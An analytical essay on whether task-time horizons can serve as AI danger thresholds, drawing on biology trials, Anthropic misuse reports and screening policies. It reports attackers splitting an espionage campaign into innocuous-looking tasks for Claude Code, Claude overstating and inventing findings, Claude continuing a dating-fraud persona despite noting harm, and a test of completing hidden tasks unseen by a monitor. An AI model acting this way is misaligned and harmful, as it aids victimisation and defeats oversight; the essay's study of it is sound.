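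Hands-on skill cannot be measured in hours of reading or reasoning. An agent that can explain a technique perfectly cannot carry it out, and a novice who has read the explanation may still fail. In the trial, only nine of 153 people completed the central tasks in up to 156 hours. METR's method would base the length of those tasks on these nine people and exclude the other 144.

Getting materials depends on suppliers, money and permission as well as expertise. A specialist who knows what to buy may still wait weeks for it, and expert hours do not include that delay.

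Short advice can also remove a long delay. If each attempt at a week-long experiment has a 25% chance of success, a novice will need four weeks on average. An expert could point out a mistake in a minute, which might raise the chance to 50% and cut the average to two weeks. A model needs a horizon of only about a minute to give the same help. On METR's measure, this is a one-minute task, even though it saves the user two weeks.

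The trial comes closest to measuring laboratory work in human time, because it recorded the days until each person succeeded. But participants worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat those days as a sign of overall efficiency, not as the length of any task. Work done entirely on a computer is easier to time. In one of Anthropic's tests, which involves predicting how RNA sequences behave and designing new ones, people may spend two to three hours, while the model gets two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Anthropic compares scores under those limits but does not estimate how long a task the model can complete. A set of such tasks could be used to estimate a time horizon for computational biology, but it would omit the bench work that most novices in the trial failed at.

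### Long projects and automated laboratories

These objections are weaker if the AI does more than advise. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for systems connected to laboratory automation tools, and say that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back. If machines do the physical work, an agent would need much of the ability that a time horizon is meant to measure to choose experiments, interpret the results and correct its mistakes over several months. Anthropic's remarks about longer research tasks also suggest that some models still fall short of experts partly because they are less persistent.

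Suppose a project consists of 20 rounds of experiments, each needing three hours of expert judgment and five days of waiting. Because each result determines the next step, this is a single connected task in METR's sense, with 60 hours of expert work spread over at least 100 days. If time horizons measured on software tasks carried over to biology, an agent would need a 60-hour horizon to have a 50% chance of finishing the project alone. If a human supervisor checked each round, the agent would only need to handle three-hour tasks, so it could help a skilled person cause harm long before it could manage the whole project.

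The example also shows that choosing good experiments would matter more than thinking quickly. If the agent did all 60 hours of thinking instantly, the project would still take 100 days. If it chose better experiments and needed only ten rounds, it would save 50 days. An evaluator would therefore want to know how many rounds the agent takes as well as how long a project it can sustain. Timing people on this work would be slow, since each attempt would take more than three months.

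Task horizons on software work could help developers judge when laboratory evidence is out of date. Opus 4.6 was released in the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, and its horizon is about six times as long as o3's, one of the models available in the trial. A developer could commit to repeating a laboratory trial after the horizon has doubled a set number of times, although it could not infer from the longer horizon how much more the new models help a novice with laboratory work.

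## Misuse directed by people

In the biology trial, people did the laboratory work and the AI gave advice. Much other misuse is divided in a similar way, with a person picking the victim, splitting up the job and checking the results. If that person needs an agent for only half an hour of work at a time, the harm would begin long before agents reached a threshold of eight or forty hours.

### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

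In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

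Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. The attackers' software divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the choice of data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, a data extraction, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

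Those hours are the agent's running time, so they don't show how long a skilled person would have taken to do the same work. The longest horizons METR had measured at the time were a little over two hours, so a company with an eight-hour threshold would have had no reason to act before this campaign.

The attackers also did not need a high success rate. If "a handful" means four or five, they got into roughly one target in seven. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an agent has that success rate on tasks six times as long as its 50% horizon. An attacker with thirty possible victims can accept that rate, but an employer probably could not.

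The supervisors were necessary because Claude made mistakes. According to Anthropic, it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Testing a credential is enough to show that it is false, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes some knowledge of the subject.

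Several security researchers doubted that the AI had done so much. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would help others recognise the attackers. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises press interviews in which researchers said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

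Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which gives some support to these doubts. A program that makes several requests a second will account for nearly all the activity even if each request is easy, so the AI's share of the activity could be much larger than its share of the skilled work. Murray warns in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders should not rely on the present weakness of AI hacking, even if the critics are right about it.

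Anthropic says the agent needed people at a few decision points, and its critics say it needed them much more often. Either way, the agent did not complete a campaign alone, but the group still broke into several organisations.

### Persuasion in a quarter of an hour

Some misuse does not require a long project. A propagandist or swindler may need only one good conversation with each target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI with skilled people at this kind of task in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

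In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

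The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They found the best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policy positions and paid them to prepare. The top performers in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control conversation, on the 100-point scale.

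| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every lead was statistically significant. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

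The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

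The limits on length and speed removed the models' entire advantage over the best human group but did not change the models' time horizons. A regulator who knew only the horizons could not have predicted the advantage or its loss. General ability may still help, since Claude Opus 4.6, which has a software horizon of about twelve hours, was consistently the most persuasive model.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

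These effects were short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on donations. Someone trying to swing an election would therefore have to reach people close to the vote or return to them often, while a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim pays.

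The participants were also paid volunteers in low-stakes text conversations with strangers, whereas real targets can ignore a message. Reaching people and holding their attention may limit harmful persuasion more than the quality of the arguments does. Neither depends much on whether a model can finish a long task.

### Thousands of invented dating partners

A fraud case from April 2026 shows that AI can carry on deceptive conversations cheaply and at scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of matches and messages and paid for more.

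Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly two a second. If a human writer sent one message a minute for 40 hours a week, the studio would have needed almost 500 writers to send as many. The studio did hire real people, about one for every three AI personas, who made the apps look authentic by handling what Claude could not, such as live video calls.

Writing one of these messages takes about a minute. The studio's instructions moved each persona through fixed stages of a relationship, so the model did not need to be able to plan over days to carry out a deception that lasted for days. Building the apps took longer, and a better coding agent would have saved the studio money on that work.

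The harm was also hard to recognise in any single exchange. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. None of the fraud cases in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so a horizon threshold that only those models had crossed would not have covered this business.

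### Sixteen half-hour steps

The spies and the dating studio both used software that split a long job into short ones. To see how much this can help, suppose a job takes a skilled person eight hours and divides into 16 half-hour steps, and an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the agent works alone and any failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing is 0.8^16, or about 3%.

If a person checks each result and has the agent repeat any failed step, each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 20 attempts and is almost certain to finish. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an 80% horizon of half an hour corresponds to a 50% horizon of two hours. An offender with such an agent could therefore complete an eight-hour job, which is four times the agent's measured 50% horizon.

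The calculation assumes that errors are visible and that retries are harmless. If x is the fraction of failures that nobody can repair, either because the supervisor misses them or because they expose the operation, then:

chance of finishing = [p / (p + (1 − p)x)]^n

Here p is the success rate at each step and n is the number of steps. A step ends in success, with probability p, or in an irreparable failure, with probability (1 − p)x. After any other failure the agent tries again, so the fraction inside the brackets is the chance that the step eventually ends well. For 16 steps at 80%, the formula gives:

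| Failures that nobody can repair | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 15% |
| All | 3% |

Supervision therefore helps much more when mistakes are obvious and easy to recover from than when they are subtle or alert the victim. A fraudster whose message fails can write to somebody else, but repeated failures against a well-defended network could alert its security staff. In the espionage case, Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

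The remaining assumption is that the steps, and repeated attempts at them, are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at a task mostly either all succeed or all fail, which counts against this assumption. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds at 80% of half-hour steps and always fails at the rest, so repeating a failed step is useless. On average, the person must then do 3.2 of the 16 steps. A skilled offender could do them in about an hour and 36 minutes, a fifth of the original work. An unskilled one could finish only if the agent could do all 16 steps, and the chance of that is still 3%.

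The 3% figure for unaided work is probably too low. METR's curve gives the same agent a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, perhaps because an agent that can do one part of a job is more likely to manage the rest, or because it can fix some of its own mistakes. At 20%, the benefit of supervision is smaller but still large.

### Scale and skill

The decomposition argument treats the supervisor's time as free. Somebody has to look at all 20 attempts, and the number of jobs that one person can supervise may determine how much damage that person does. If each check takes five minutes whatever the length of the step, a longer horizon saves a great deal of attention:

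| 80% horizon | Steps in an eight-hour job | Supervision per job | Jobs supervised in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 16 | 100 min | 5 |
| 2 h | 4 | 25 min | 19 |
| 8 h | 1 | 6 min | 77 |

A sixteenfold longer horizon lets one offender run 16 times as many operations only if longer work takes no more time to check. If checking takes a sixth of the time the work would take a person, each job needs 100 minutes of supervision at every horizon, and the offender gains nothing. Break-ins fit the table better than fraud by conversation does, because checking whether an intruder has gained access is often quick. In the espionage campaign, the agent did hours of work with a few minutes of human attention.

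More recent cases are consistent with this. Anthropic describes extortion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one breach, they took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says even lone operators sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't represent typical misuse.

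Longer horizons also reduce the skill an offender needs. The unskilled offender cannot do any step that defeats the agent, so the agent must complete all 16 half-hour steps itself. If it can do 95% of such steps instead of 80%, its chance of completing all 16 rises from 3% to 44%. On METR's curve with a β of 1, that improvement corresponds to a 50% horizon growing from two hours to nine and a half. The same improvement saves the skilled offender, who could already finish the job, a little over an hour. Horizon length may therefore be a better indicator of how many people could commit a crime than of whether an expert could.

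*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the offender, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, explaining about 8% of its variation.

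The longest horizon that METR measured for a Claude model rose from about one hour to twelve hours over roughly the same year. The two trends are consistent with the reply about scale and skill, but two half-years of data are too few to establish a link. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in the score, which Anthropic devised itself, and they studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail.

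The number of attack techniques an offender used was also a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, its software set it apart, because it linked the techniques and let Claude act on the results. METR measures a model's time horizon with its own standard set-up, so an offender's software could make the model more dangerous without changing its published horizon. Anthropic reports that free attack frameworks now provide much of what GTG-1002 built for itself.

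Software can also replace the human supervisor. The dating studio needed nobody to read each message, and a program can test whether some steps worked and repeat those that failed. Operations then grow through automated checking rather than a longer horizon. AI can also reduce the skill needed for misuse without a long horizon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware when the best models had horizons of about two hours.

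### Which misuse a horizon tracks

Time horizons are most informative about intrusion and extortion with many linked stages, particularly where defenders punish mistakes or where one offender attacks many victims. A developer would still have to set the threshold well below the length of the whole operation. In the example above, a supervised agent with a 50% horizon of two hours could complete an eight-hour job. A developer that waited for an eight-hour horizon would be two doublings late, or about seven months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

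Task horizon is a partial guide to the risk from AI used to prepare attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts used AI to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Writing such software is programming, which METR's suite measures best, but the offender can run each version and send it back for repair, so a model's success without help understates what the offender can achieve. A longer horizon would help more with work inside a network, and the 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

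Task horizons largely do not measure the risk from persuasion, romance fraud and short expert advice to a capable person. In each case, the AI does a task that is only minutes long, and the damage depends on how many people it reaches, how far they trust it or what the user can do with the answer. An experiment like that of Hackenburg and colleagues can test the relevant ability directly, as the novice laboratory trial did for biology. Developers could repeat such experiments with each new generation of models.

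Providers can also track how much human attention misuse requires. Anthropic estimated people's share of the effort in GTG-1002 from its own records, and found the dating studio by looking across thousands of conversations that each seemed harmless. If AI companies regularly published the human time spent per victim in major cases, regulators could see whether it fell as horizons lengthened, and whether it also fell in kinds of misuse where horizons play no part.

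## Equal usefulness, unequal danger

A model with a short horizon can do a lot of harm through persuasion or romance fraud. A model with a long horizon, meanwhile, may be valuable without being especially dangerous, because METR's task suite consists mostly of software work that employers pay for. Critics of a general threshold therefore argue that it would in effect measure economic value rather than danger, and so restrict ordinary coding assistants while leaving some hazardous models unrestricted.

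### A safety chart for investors

METR's founders set it up in 2023 to give the public and policymakers independent evidence about AI, but investors became a large part of the audience for its task-horizon chart. A New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express describes Wall Street studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for higher scores. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture-capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the one exponential curve to bet on and projected that agents would reliably do a year of expert work by 2034. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, thinks people are reading too much into the chart.

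The chart is a loose guide to economic value too. According to the Times article, METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had become 19% slower. A 2026 follow-up found a speed-up of about 20%. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated. If an agent that needed ten six-minute corrections now needs five twelve-minute ones, its supervisor saves no time. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.

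Developers currently benefit from publishing long task horizons, which attract customers and money. A threshold that imposed restrictions at eight hours would give them a reason to report seven hours instead.

### When an agent costs more than a person

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the level of spending at which the agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. Below that level the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. The measure assumes that agents make quick gains and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress at a steadier rate.

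METR estimated the labor cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR calculated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the hours on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

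Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, which means that $3,300 spent on the agent bought a speed-up of about 1.3%, the same as if the money had been spent on a person. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected the contest's progress.

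The figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, so a threshold in dollars would be even harder to set than one in hours. The ranking of the two models also reverses at the lowest cost. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target.

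The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out the newest models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR tested it on a cheaper version of the contest and found it markedly better than two earlier Anthropic models, but thought Anthropic might have trained them on similar tasks.

These modest results are compatible with Redwood Research's estimate that leading agents complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost. An agent may be cheap on a job it can finish and still stop making progress on an open-ended search for improvements. On Redwood's estimate, an eight-hour task that costs $1,200 to give to a person at $150 an hour costs $36 to give to an agent. That share has not risen as models have improved, although Ord had raised the possibility that agents' costs would grow faster than their horizons, in which case METR's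 trend would partly reflect higher spending.

Cost is relevant to danger in AI research because one test in safety policies is whether a model could replace researchers at a competitive price. If agents beat people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no value. METR notes that if this were true of all frontier AI research, it would meet many developers' definitions of automated AI R&D. A regulator would then need another measure to track further progress. METR (2026) suggests the ratio of human to agent cost for the same result, which still works when agents are always cheaper.

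Comparing an agent's cost with ordinary wages is misleading when assessing misuse. Someone planning a biological attack cannot hire a virologist at $150 an hour, because nearly all virologists would refuse. An agent that costs ten times as much could still be the only help available.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training sets), but anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the two differ on hacking. A probe watches the model's internal activity for traffic that seems related to hacking, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block it. On most services, Fable passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. These filters triggered in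 all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable's results on them were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

A time horizon measured on the shared weights would be the same for both products, although the public can get much more help with an attack from one than from the other. The measurement can still be right, because a capability threshold is supposed to show what a model could do without safeguards, so that the developer knows whether it needs them. If thieves stole the weights, they could run the model without Fable's filters, and the difference between the products would disappear.

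It would be a mistake to use the model's task horizon as a measure of how dangerous the product is, or to measure the horizon on the product and attribute the result to the model. METR's suite includes hacking tasks, so an evaluator who ran it on Fable would be testing two models at once, because the older one would answer some of the questions.

Models with different weights can also be equally capable in general but differ in a dangerous field. On Anthropic's general capability index, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73, a gap much smaller than the margin of error on either score. But with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in the card. The index combines dozens of benchmarks and is broader than METR's software suite, yet it did not reflect this difference.

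### Training without the dangerous texts

A developer can also separate usefulness from danger before training, by removing hazardous material from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove texts about biology relevant to weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspect documents, then a classifier to check them. The filtered models lacked most of the hazardous knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

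The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was over ten times more training than models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove a filter that sits outside the model.

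*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training data did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and for the largest it reduced performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. The models were far smaller than commercial ones.

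If these results hold for the best models, a developer could build two models with the same software horizon, only one of which knew the biology. A threshold in hours would require the same biological safeguards for both, even though the filtered model would not need them.

The filtered model might not stay harmless, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use hazardous information given to them, for example through a search tool. An agent with a long horizon could spend hours finding and reading papers that its developer had kept out of its training data, so filtering probably protects less as horizons lengthen. Filtering is also less practical for hacking, because attackers need much of the same knowledge that programmers need to repair software.

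### Models that design molecules

Biological design models pose the opposite problem. Researchers train them on protein or DNA sequences to predict how a sequence will behave or to propose new ones. They cannot debug a program or plan a project, so their horizon on METR's tasks would be zero, however capable they were in biology.

Some outputs of protein design models could be hazardous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source design software to rewrite proteins of concern, a category that includes toxins. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for such proteins, but their software did not reliably recognise the rewritten versions. After the researchers and the companies updated the software, it caught many more of the versions most likely to still work. The study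 showed that a model with no time horizon could weaken a safeguard, though it took place on computers and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful.

A policy based only on task horizons would miss such models. Regulators can deal with them separately, as a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

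General models are also starting to do this work. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports Anthropic's claim that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets did so strongly, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic also compares its general models with specialised ones at predicting whether altered virus shells will still package their contents. An agent could in principle run a design model, sort its proposals and try again, and its horizon would affect how much of this it could do without an expert. Testing the agent or the design model alone could underestimate the hazard of using them together.

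### The burden on coding tools

Safeguards can make a model less useful even when a developer aims them carefully. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, still scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

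A small false-alarm rate affects many people when serious misuse is rare. Suppose a coding assistant handles a million sessions a day, ten of which are attempts at a serious attack, and its safeguards interrupt 5% of sessions. Even if they catch all ten attempts, they also interrupt 49,990 harmless sessions.

Better filters can reduce this burden. Anthropic says its newer biology safeguards wrongly stop 85% fewer harmless medical questions than Fable 5's original ones did. Its engineers could improve them because they knew which kind of request to block. A threshold in hours isn't tied to a particular harm, so a developer whose model crosses eight hours would not know whether to filter questions about viruses, software flaws or neither.

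Developers can adopt some safeguards without identifying a specific harm. A developer could protect the weights against theft, monitor agents inside the company and limit how long they run unattended, all without refusing customers' requests. These measures are more reasonable responses to a long task horizon than a filter on biology questions, and they mainly address autonomy risk.

### The defence of a general measure

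Supporters of a general threshold can accept that models with equal horizons may not be equally dangerous and still rely on the argument from inability that METR used for OpenAI's models. A short horizon is good evidence that an agent acting by itself is safe, even if a long one is poor evidence that it is dangerous. The argument doesn't cover design models.

Usefulness and danger are also hardest to separate when the concern is autonomy. An agent needs to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them whether it is building a payment system or taking over a network. Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model with a high score would be very useful to Anthropic, but the score would also be evidence that the model could replace the company's researchers.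 Mythos 5.1 scored below the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a model that could replace them.

The same overlap exists in some biological work. Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams with plant-disease specialists wrote plans that scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell these plans from the others. Anthropic treats the exercise as evidence about weapons because the question in both cases is whether a model can stand in for rare expertise.

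Specific tests also have weaknesses. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being persuaded were simulated. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. A developer that relies only on such tests could lose its warning in a domain and have nothing to replace it.

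A general measure also gives some protection against harms that nobody has modelled, since a new kind of attack may need an agent that can work for a long time. But it can only give people a reason to look for a new harm, and can't show them which harm to look for.

### Ability as one part of risk

The danger a model poses also depends on who can use it, which safeguards are in place and what the model tends to do. Suppose a would-be attacker who gets unrestricted help from a model has a 10% chance of carrying out a serious attack. A thousand would-be attackers try the public version, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten get through, and on average one succeeds. If 200 vetted organisations use the unrestricted version and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to use it for an attack, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.02.

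In this example, the version with fewer safeguards poses less risk because fewer people can use it. If a better model raised the chance of success to 20%, both figures would double. If all thousand attackers obtained the original model's weights, the expected number of attacks would rise to 100. No horizon measurement could distinguish the two original versions from each other or from the case where attackers have the weights, because the model's ability is the same in all three.

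Models' inclinations affect how Anthropic rates their risk. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It raised the rating because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

A model's danger also depends on how well it is overseen. In one test of whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile replaced the monitor with a stronger model. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings against the old monitor, when Anthropic optimised its instructions in the same way. Anthropic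 therefore judged that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview was at release. A time horizon would have reflected any gain in the model's ability to work on long tasks, but not the improvement in the monitor.

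## General scores as triggers for specific tests

A time horizon is a weak basis for choosing a model's safeguards, but a screening trigger doesn't need to be as strong an indicator, because reaching it only starts the danger tests that determine those safeguards. Magic and Microsoft have policies with such triggers, and METR has written a template for one. All three use general scores, but none specifies a time horizon.

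### Three screening policies

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It lets a developer treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk while three conditions hold. The model must score below a General Capability Threshold, a list of cutoffs on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also score below a second list of cutoffs, on easy-to-run tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. METR left the cutoffs blank but meant them to be below the best scores of early 2024. For reference, it gives the scores of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 85.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

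If any one score reaches its threshold, the developer must begin full tests for dangerous capabilities and build whatever safeguards the results show are needed. It must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate. For early warning, the developer estimates how much training compute would push its models past the thresholds, and consults an outside auditor about the forecast every three to six months.

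Magic, a company that builds AI coding models, uses its models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as a trigger for further testing. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, if a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add full tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards to its policy before much further development or any public release. If the tests aren't ready, Magic halts development until they are. The coding score triggers tests for biological weapons as well as for hacking, AI research and self-replication.

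Magic's 50% mark was close to the best scores of mid-2024. METR's template lists 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems dated April to June of that year. LiveCodeBench's problems change over time, so a 50% mark keeps its meaning only if the developer also keeps the set of problems the same.

Microsoft screens for six general abilities that it considers precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and autonomy with planning and tool use. It tests models during training, before release and then at least every six months. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates it low, medium, high or critical for each danger it tracks.

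Microsoft has never set a number for this trigger. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond them in most of the six. Under that definition, a new model that only matched the best existing models would not have gone on to the deeper assessment, even if those models were already dangerous. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still uses the term but no longer defines it, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

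Microsoft does use human labour time in its second stage, to rate autonomy risk. A model is at medium risk if it can do software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, and at high risk if it can do a range of general tasks worth multiple days and recover from complex errors. Microsoft therefore uses task length as a threshold only for autonomy, and a broader set of scores to decide which models to examine.

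| | Metric | Value | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | General tests, plus cheap tests for each danger | Blank, meant to be below the best of early 2024 | Full danger tests and matching safeguards | A draft that binds only developers who adopt it |
| Magic | LiveCodeBench | 50% | Full danger tests, or a halt until they are ready | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
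| Microsoft | Six general abilities | No number | Deeper assessment of each danger | Revised in February 2026, with a review due within a year |

### Misses and false alarms

Screening has two stages. A first test that takes few resources determines which models get full testing, which is a large undertaking. For example, 36 of the 122 pages in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models cover frontier-risk evaluations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

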